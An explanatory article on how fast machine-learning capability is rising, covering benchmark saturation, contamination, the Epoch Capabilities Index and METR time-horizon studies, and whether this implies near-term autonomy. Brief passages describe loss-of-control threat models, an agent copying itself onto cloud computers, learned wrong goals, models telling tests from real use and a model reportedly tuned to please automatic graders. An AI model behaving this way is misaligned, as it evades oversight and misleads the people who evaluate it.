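# How fast machine learning is improving, and whether that makes machine autonomy a near-term concern

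## What the growth argument claims and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its best-known products are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly operate other software. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Their scores on most tests have risen quickly since about 2019, and many researchers, executives and officials infer that machines able to work and decide without human direction are only a few years away. Others accept the scores but don't think they support that conclusion.

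The inference has four parts, and a person can hold some of them without the rest.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Measured capability is rising fast. | Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule); the length of task that a model can finish alone |
| The rise will continue. | Growth in computing power, data and better algorithms; theories of how far AI can speed up its own development; the record of past forecasts |
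| Capability of this kind amounts to autonomy: carrying a task through, choosing the steps and correcting errors, without human direction. | Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems; measurements of the research that AI systems do inside AI companies; reports of how systems behave outside tests |
| Autonomy will soon displace people, at work or in control. | Data on jobs and productivity; reports of incidents in which systems exceeded their instructions; surveys of experts |

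Much of the confusion in the debate comes from people treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A record score on a mathematics test is evidence about whether capability is rising. It is only weak evidence about employment, which also depends on what firms buy and what customers accept, and it is almost no evidence about whether a system will stop when someone tells it to.

"Near-term" here means within roughly one to five years of October 2026, so by late 2031 at the latest. A much-discussed forecast from March 2025 falls within that period. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, predicted that within five years such systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) quotes that forecast and disputes it.

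The idea is much older than the systems it now concerns. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk on BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that a schoolmaster would educate with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He raised both kinds of displacement, from jobs and from control. Intellectuals would fear "being put out of a job", but he thought they were probably mistaken, since keeping up with the machines would give them plenty to do. He also thought the machines would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and that we should expect them at some stage "to take control". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) proposed a mechanism now usually called recursive self-improvement. A machine better than any person at every intellectual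 activity would also be better at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the twentieth century ended. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* also quotes Good's proviso that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it.

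### How developers make a model, and what turns it into an agent

A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Pre-training sets most of those weights. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, often with images and sound, and at each point it predicts the next fragment. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network comes to represent grammar and facts because they help it predict, without anyone programming them in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write for policymakers, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which continues a text fluently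 but does not yet follow instructions well.

Post-training refines the base model, and one of its main methods is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the score comes from people who say which of two answers they prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests.

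That difference matters a good deal for the growth argument, because a developer can cheaply run millions of attempts at a task when a program can check the result (a verifiable task). Choosing what to research next, or deciding whether a company should enter a new market, is a judgement task. Assessments of such decisions come late or rest on opinion, so they provide little training signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open how far progress will spread to fields where data are scarce and performance is hard to assess.

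Reinforcement learning has also produced models that write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Such a model can break a problem into parts and compare alternatives, but it uses more computation when answering. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation. Earlier gains came largely from making models bigger and pre-training them on more data.

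On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when developers place it inside software, known as a harness or scaffolding, that supplies tools and a memory and lets it take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix in a program. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns an instruction to open a file, and the harness opens it and sends back the contents. The model then outputs a change, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and sends any failures back to the model. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the budget runs out.

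So the same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, and an agent's test score measures the model and the harness together. Running in a loop also doesn't show how autonomous an agent is, because the user chose the goal, a developer chose the tools, and only measurement can show how well the agent recovers from its own mistakes around the fortieth step.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

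A system's capability is what it can do, its propensity is what it tends to do when free to choose, and its opportunity is what its surroundings allow it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* analyses loss of control along these lines, saying that a system would need the relevant abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a setting that lets it do so. The report describes the setting by how critical the connected systems are (a power grid, a payment network), what access the AI has (the internet, cloud computers) and what permissions it holds (to run code, to move money). An agent with cloud access could in principle start new computers and copy itself onto them, but a customer-service chatbot without that access could not, however capable it was.

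Capability, propensity and opportunity each have to be studied differently. Testers measure capability by trying to get the best performance they can from a system. Propensity is harder to measure, partly because training does not reliably instil the goal the developers intended. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It was able to reach the coin but had learned the wrong goal. Some models can also now tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Opportunity depends on the people who deploy a system, who can quickly widen or narrow it without changing the model.

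Displacement of work means machines doing tasks or jobs that people were paid to do. A machine may take over a third of someone's tasks without eliminating the job, which may change or even pay better. The report cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, are exposed to general-purpose AI. Exposure means only that AI could perform or assist with tasks in those jobs. For an employer, opportunity means adopting AI, which requires the firm to buy the system, reorganise around it and answer for its errors.

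Displacement of control means that people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems on important matters. The report's own term, "loss of control", refers to the extreme case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Displacement can also be partial, as when a board keeps formal authority over a system it can no longer check or do without.

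Either kind of displacement can happen without the other. A publisher might replace all its translators with software it can switch off, and an agent could copy itself to an outside server without taking anyone's job. The two are still connected, because giving agents work usually means giving them access and permissions too.

### What exponential growth implies, and what a straight line leaves open

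A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double however large it already is. If the doubling time is *d* months, a year holds 12/*d* doublings, so

yearly growth factor = 2^(12/*d*).

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. If it doubles every four months, the yearly factor is 2^3, or 8. Over five years, these rates compound to factors of about 380 and 33,000.

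Both rates have appeared in work on METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that successive models complete at a fixed success rate. Using evidence from before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said the best systems could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that this length was doubling every seven months. After four years at that pace, 30 minutes becomes 58 hours, or a week and a half of work. With four-month doublings, it becomes 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. A statistical reanalysis of METR's more recent data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months at the 50% success rate, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.1. Even within that fairly narrow range, yearly growth varies from about 5-fold to 9.5-fold.

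Charts of such growth normally use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards is a multiplication (1, 10, 100) and steady doubling appears as a straight line. The line is good evidence that the quantity has been doubling steadily over the period plotted. It carries no information about where the doubling stops, and a little algebra shows why. Take the standard S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling *L*:

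*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))).

Here *k* sets the early growth rate and *m* is the midpoint, the date at which *h* reaches half the ceiling. Long before *m*, the curve is almost exactly the exponential *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves this exponential unchanged, so early data cannot be used to distinguish a low ceiling from one twice or a thousand times as high.

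Signs of a slowdown also appear late. The curve falls below the exponential by the fraction *h*/*L*, so at a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is only 10%, which ordinary scatter between models can hide. If the early doubling time is four months, the curve reaches its midpoint about 13 months after that.

The real data show the same ambiguity. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results up to November 2025 and found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They grant that continued exponential growth is plausible and that data alone cannot exclude either shape. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay in reply, reports that the next model released landed well above their curve. That miss is strong evidence against the ceiling they estimated, but it does not rule out a higher ceiling with a later midpoint, which would fit the new point too. In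 the reanalysis that gave the 4.3-month figure, four growth shapes fitted the past about equally well but led to very different forecasts. Month-long tasks (at 50% success) arrived in September 2028 under steady doubling and in November 2027 under an accelerating curve, and they almost never arrived under the curve that levels off.

Any forecast therefore has to draw on something besides the trend line. Ge and colleagues draw on the technology's history. In their account, gains from bigger base models flattened, gains from trained reasoning took over, and growth will fade unless another advance of that size arrives. Air-speed records followed a similar course, according to an Astral Codex Ten essay. Each type of engine improved until a better type replaced it, and the last type topped out at about 3,500 km/h. For someone who doesn't understand the process behind a trend, the essay proposes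 a rule of thumb that the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the AI trend is dated from 2019, the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two. Anyone who knows what data centres cost or how much training data remains should use that knowledge instead.

The choice of vertical scale raises a separate problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR's method does not use release dates to estimate a model's time horizon, so the exponential pattern is a finding rather than an assumption. But they find that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. "Eight times a year" describes the length of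 the tasks, and a model with eight times the horizon need not be eight times as capable in any other sense. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* notes that if capability rose in simple proportion to task length, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before it.

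## Benchmark scores and how fast hard tests are solved

On most benchmarks, models at first score close to the minimum because nearly all the problems are too hard. Scores then climb until they approach the maximum and the test no longer separates the best models, which is called saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) follows MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, from release to saturation. GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when the exam came out in 2020 (guessing earns 25%). GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. MMLU was therefore useful for about four years. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress,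 says benchmarks usually last one to three years.

### How long two harder tests lasted

Humanity's Last Exam, from early 2025, shares an author with MMLU and has harder questions across a similarly wide range of subjects. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, with answers that a program can check. Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025.

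The first Tier 4 scores were low. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market question from launch day, lists 6.25% as the best result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems in one run, and eight in two runs combined. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* covers the next large gain, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* covers the one after that. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, gives the score as 97.6% and says Epoch then declared the tier saturated. LLM Reference, a model-score tracker that cites Epoch's data file, lists a perfect score from a run that began on 29 September.

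| Test | Date | Model | Score | Task set | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | Original | Lee |
| MMLU | 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | Original | Lee |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | Original | Lee |
| Humanity's Last Exam | April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 | 44.7% | Original | Lee |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | 6.25% | Original | Manifold |
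| FrontierMath Tier 4 | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected | The Decoder |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected | QbitAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | Corrected | LLM Reference |

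The Tier 4 rows are not a single series, because Epoch AI changed the problems partway through. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two problems, and that one of the faults was in its own grading program. In June it released a corrected set of 43 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key marks a correct solution as a failure, so the old set probably understated what models could do, and part of the increase from 38% to 88% comes from the correction. Scores on the corrected set alone still rose steeply. GPT-5.5, a model from April, scores about 75% on it according to The Decoder, and by the end of September the best score was 100%.

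Scores also depend on the harness and the computing budget, so anyone comparing two scores needs to know whether these were the same. AgentWiki, a secondary source, gives 48% on Tier 4 for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates several steps of mathematical work, and 19% for the Gemini 3.1 Pro model alone. Epoch's and OpenAI's own FrontierMath results have also differed. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation per problem or tested on a different subset.

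Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to solved in about 14 months. Humanity's Last Exam had been out for slightly longer than that when Lee reported a best score below 50%. A likely but untested reason for the difference is that mathematics with checkable answers suits reinforcement learning, whereas a broad exam also requires specialist knowledge from dozens of fields. Whatever the reason, the rapid progress on Tier 4 is a poor guide to how quickly models will solve the next test.

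Estimates of what a given generation of models can reach are also a poor guide to future scores. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI pooled the runs of many models and found that 57% of FrontierMath's problems had been solved by at least one of them. It guessed that repeating all those runs indefinitely would bring the total to less than 70%. That may well have been true of those models, but Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers the following June, though corrections to the benchmark's answers raised its score somewhat. Epoch has since moved on to problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of 68 open conjectures on a budget of $300 per conjecture.

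### Leaked answers and faulty grading

A model can also score well because questions or answers from the benchmark were in its training data, which is called contamination. The model may then reproduce a solution instead of working it out. The usual safeguard is to keep some problems secret and compare scores on the secret and public problems.

This check matters more for FrontierMath than for most benchmarks, because OpenAI paid for it and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 items, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. On the three easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of those it couldn't. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The results make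 it hard to attribute the model's Tier 4 score to memory, though with so few problems a small leak could easily go unnoticed.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming ability, did much worse in a similar check. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on the proposed fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describe. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct solutions.

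Contamination raises benchmark scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two effects don't simply cancel. Once a model has solved nearly all the problems with sound tests, many of the remaining points depend on problems with faulty ones. A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on those problems, because its solution is more likely to match the odd details the tests require. Gains near the top of such a benchmark may therefore reflect contamination more than skill, which is a good reason to distrust the last few points on any old public test. Epoch now rates SWE-bench Verified as flawed.

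### Joining many tests into one scale

If each benchmark stays useful for only a few years, no single one can measure a decade of progress, so Epoch built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine many short-lived tests into one long scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques that examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

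Each model *m* gets one number for its ability, *C*. Each benchmark *b* gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes with ability around that point. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of nearly equal ability very well, but gives almost no information about models far above or below its difficulty.

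Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. On WeirdML, a model with an ability of 140 is 5.4 points below the difficulty and should score 1/(1 + e^(0.08 × 5.4)), or 39%. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above it and should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, the same two models should score about 25% and 72%. The same ten-point difference in ability therefore produces a lead of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

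Epoch starts with the scores, of course, and has to work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives the gap in ability as

*C*(B) − *C*(A) = [ln(*p*(B)/(1 − *p*(B))) − ln(*p*(A)/(1 − *p*(A)))] / *α*,

where *p* is a model's score. For WeirdML that is (0.36 + 0.45)/0.08, or about 10. For ARC-AGI it is (0.94 + 1.10)/0.21, again about 10.

This calculation assumes that we know the slopes, but we don't. If we arbitrarily set A at 140 and B at 150, the four scores determine the two difficulties and two slopes exactly, and almost any scores would fit as long as B led on both tests. The method becomes informative with more models. A third model's two scores give two separate estimates of its ability, and if they disagree, the fit can only approximate the scores. Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, with an allowance for noise, and fixes only Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130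 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

An ECI score means nothing on its own. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and says that a specialised model can rank low despite being excellent in its own field. It also notes that the index has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. The ECI will overrate a model that its developer has tuned to do well on popular benchmarks.

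### The faster rise since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

Later scores have kept to the faster rate. According to an Epoch AI update, the top score has risen linearly at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't write out their reasoning first. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* then put that model at 167 in September, which raises the average since GPT-5 to 16 points a year. Progress within that period was uneven. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out between April and July, and all scored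 between 161 and 162.5. Each of those scores has an uncertainty range about six points wide, so the gap between one release and the next is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

The slower rate before 2024 is less certain. In the updated table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 in March 2023 and the best model of April 2024 scores 127.6, a rise of only 1.4 points in 13 months. The average of 8 points a year depends on the large jump from earlier models to GPT-4, and Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a range of 120.8 to 130.1. "Nearly doubled" is a reasonable summary of the central estimates, but the early scores are too uncertain to support a precise ratio or a precise month.

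A separate study by Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by using only data from 2023 onwards. The researchers fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. They found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), but not on the fourth, WeirdML. On those three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions.

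Two straight lines describe one change of pace around 2024 followed by steady progress at the new rate, rather than continuous acceleration. If AI systems were already speeding up their own development enough to affect the frontier, the line should have steepened again. Detecting that kind of acceleration was a hoped-for use of the ECI, but a rise from 14 or 15 points a year to 16 is too small, given the uncertainty, to count as one.

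### Whether the ruler has equal steps

Measuring progress in points per year assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, at least in theory, going from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that this assumption isn't justified for any existing measure of AI capability. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees on a thermometer is as much warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but exam marks may not be evenly spaced in this way. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would make little sense to say she is 50% better.

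The gaps between models' ECI scores depend on the curve the index assumes. Under the logistic formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88% on that benchmark. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores just as well but would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. He points out that replacing each ECI score with the model's rank barely changes the chart, since the correlation between scores and ranks is about 0.97.

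His more serious objection is that the tests change along with the models. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. By his calculation, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. They also concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers trained the new reasoning models in. Epoch's method can correct for sharper tests, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. If that assumption fails, some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the new tests. The mix is still changing, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven more benchmarks would feed into the index.

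Lewis admits that the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive. The explanation does account for WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope and no speed-up.

The same progress can look steady on one accurate measure and explosive on another. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of fifteen ECI points a year would mean three doublings of the time horizon each year, or growth by a factor of about eight.

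Different scales for measuring capability still agree on a good deal. Newer frontier models beat older ones on nearly every test, and the models rank in much the same order on each. Any scale that preserves the order of the scores will therefore show capability rising, however it spaces them, and Lewis accepts this. Three of Epoch's four measures also show a change of pace in 2024, which is harder to dismiss than a change in one measure would be. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ECI and the mathematics index share some of their tests, and all three measures lean towards problems with checkable answers. The fast improvement is about as well established as anything in the field, and the speed-up is probable, but the figure of "twice as fast" applies to only one index.

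Measuring how long a test lasts in calendar time partly avoids the dispute. Tier 4 lasted 14 months whichever scale one prefers, although that figure depends on how hard Epoch made the problems.

### From scores to unsupervised work

Most benchmarks leave out much of what makes autonomous work hard. As Lee puts it, their tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In real jobs, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change partway through, and sometimes nobody has yet decided what needs doing. A model that answers a Tier 4 problem has solved a very hard problem, but one that someone else chose and knew had an answer.

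A single score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results from AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched on 17 November 2026, got 62.5% of the questions right on all five independent attempts. A model with a 91% chance of success on every attempt would do about equally well, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. That model would get an excellent score on the usual test of one attempt per question, but a firm that wants to leave the work unchecked would have to accept at least one wrong answer in five tries on more than a third of the questions.

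Early opinions of the same model suggest that a model can be good at hard problems but poor at judging what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's view of a new product, based on user reactions rather than a controlled test. But the fault he describes would be hard to detect with a benchmark that gives precise instructions, and a benchmark that uses an automatic grader might even reward it.

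Longer tests would help only up to a point. Lee expects that as tasks lengthen to weeks or months, the gap between what testers can measure and what people care about will grow, partly because employers also struggle to judge human work over such long periods.

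## How long a task AI can finish alone: the time-horizon studies

A benchmark score is a percentage of problems solved, which is hard to translate into an amount of work. In March 2025 METR proposed a more familiar unit, hours of skilled human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. People who think autonomous AI is close probably cite METR's chart of these horizons more often than any other evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff and is funded mainly by philanthropy, though the major AI companies give it free computing credits.

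### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a collection of computer tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. It combined three sets of tasks because no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The first set has 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, RE-Bench, has research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. One long task is to write functions that process payments and catch duplicates arriving in different currencies and time zones. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average, according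 to Gary Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

Next, METR recruits software engineers and times them on the tasks, usually with about four attempts at each. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's length is 60 minutes, whereas an ordinary average would give 70. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

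METR then gives the same instructions to a model inside an agent harness, runs it several times without help and records whether each run passes. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model passes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for 12 hours, because the calculation doesn't include the time the model takes.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon, METR's original formula amounts to

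ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂*h* − log₂*t*).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and *β* is how much that logarithm drops each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that many variants of one problem don't dominate the result. It plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

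Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. The hour therefore has to be halved 1.39/0.6, or 2.31, times, which makes the 80% horizon 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 14% chance of finishing an eight-hour task, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 18 seconds or less.

The gap can be wider than that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which imply a *β* of about 0.4. Older models had about the same 80% horizon, so Opus 4.5 set its record by succeeding more often on long tasks, with little gain in reliability on short ones.

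### What a 50% chance means in practice

The time horizon at high reliability matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and it depends on the formula used to estimate it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compares it with a simpler rule, in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two methods rank models in nearly the same order and give horizons of similar size. The study treats METR's curve as a convenient summary, not an explanation of how a model's reasoning fails.

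Curves with similar 50% horizons can still differ widely at other success rates and task lengths. Under the exponential rule, the chance of success for the model with the one-hour horizon halves with every additional hour of task length. Its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, compared with 12 on METR's curve, and its 99% horizon would be 52 seconds, compared with 18. On an eight-hour task, its chance of success would be 0.4%, compared with 14% on METR's curve. The 50% horizon is the most dependable part of the measurement, but it matters least to someone deciding which work to leave unchecked.

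The data suggest that a model with a 50% chance of success is closer to reliably solving half the tasks and reliably failing the rest than to having an even chance on each. METR ran each model on the same task several times. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent and had the fitted chances of success, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been unanimous (all passes or all failures), but 83% were. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, and rerunning it on a task it has failed will help less than the 50% figure suggests.

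This also limits what the curve can show about errors during a long job. Agents may succeed less often on longer tasks because they have more chances to go wrong, or because longer tasks more often include a step they can't do at all. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues from METR's run-level data, a time-horizon curve can't identify the rate of failure within a task. Estimating that rate requires both repeated runs of the same task and assumptions that the data don't verify.

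### The series from 2019 to early 2026

The March 2025 study found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the original set of 170 tasks (TH1) to 228 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

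| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in brackets are confidence intervals. The first row hardly changed, but METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newer trend uses their old estimates. The other rows show faster growth because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. So the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth mainly because METR changed the tasks. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks and thinks the new ones have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

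A commentary called *METR Time Horizons* estimated from the new figures that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation.

The next table shows how time horizons have risen across models. The values up to Opus 4.5 come from TH1.1, the Opus 4.6 value comes from Lee, and the last value comes from METR's regularly updated chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

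| Model | Released or added to the chart | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
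| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Lower bound only |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left little evidence of the task length at which it would usually fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member counts 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR regards any value above 16 hours on it as unreliable.

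The time horizon measures tasks in hours of human work, a unit that means much the same in 2019 and 2026. This was supposed to help it outlast ordinary benchmarks, but METR still needs tasks of the right length, and the TH1.1 suite was useful for measuring frontier models for only a few months.

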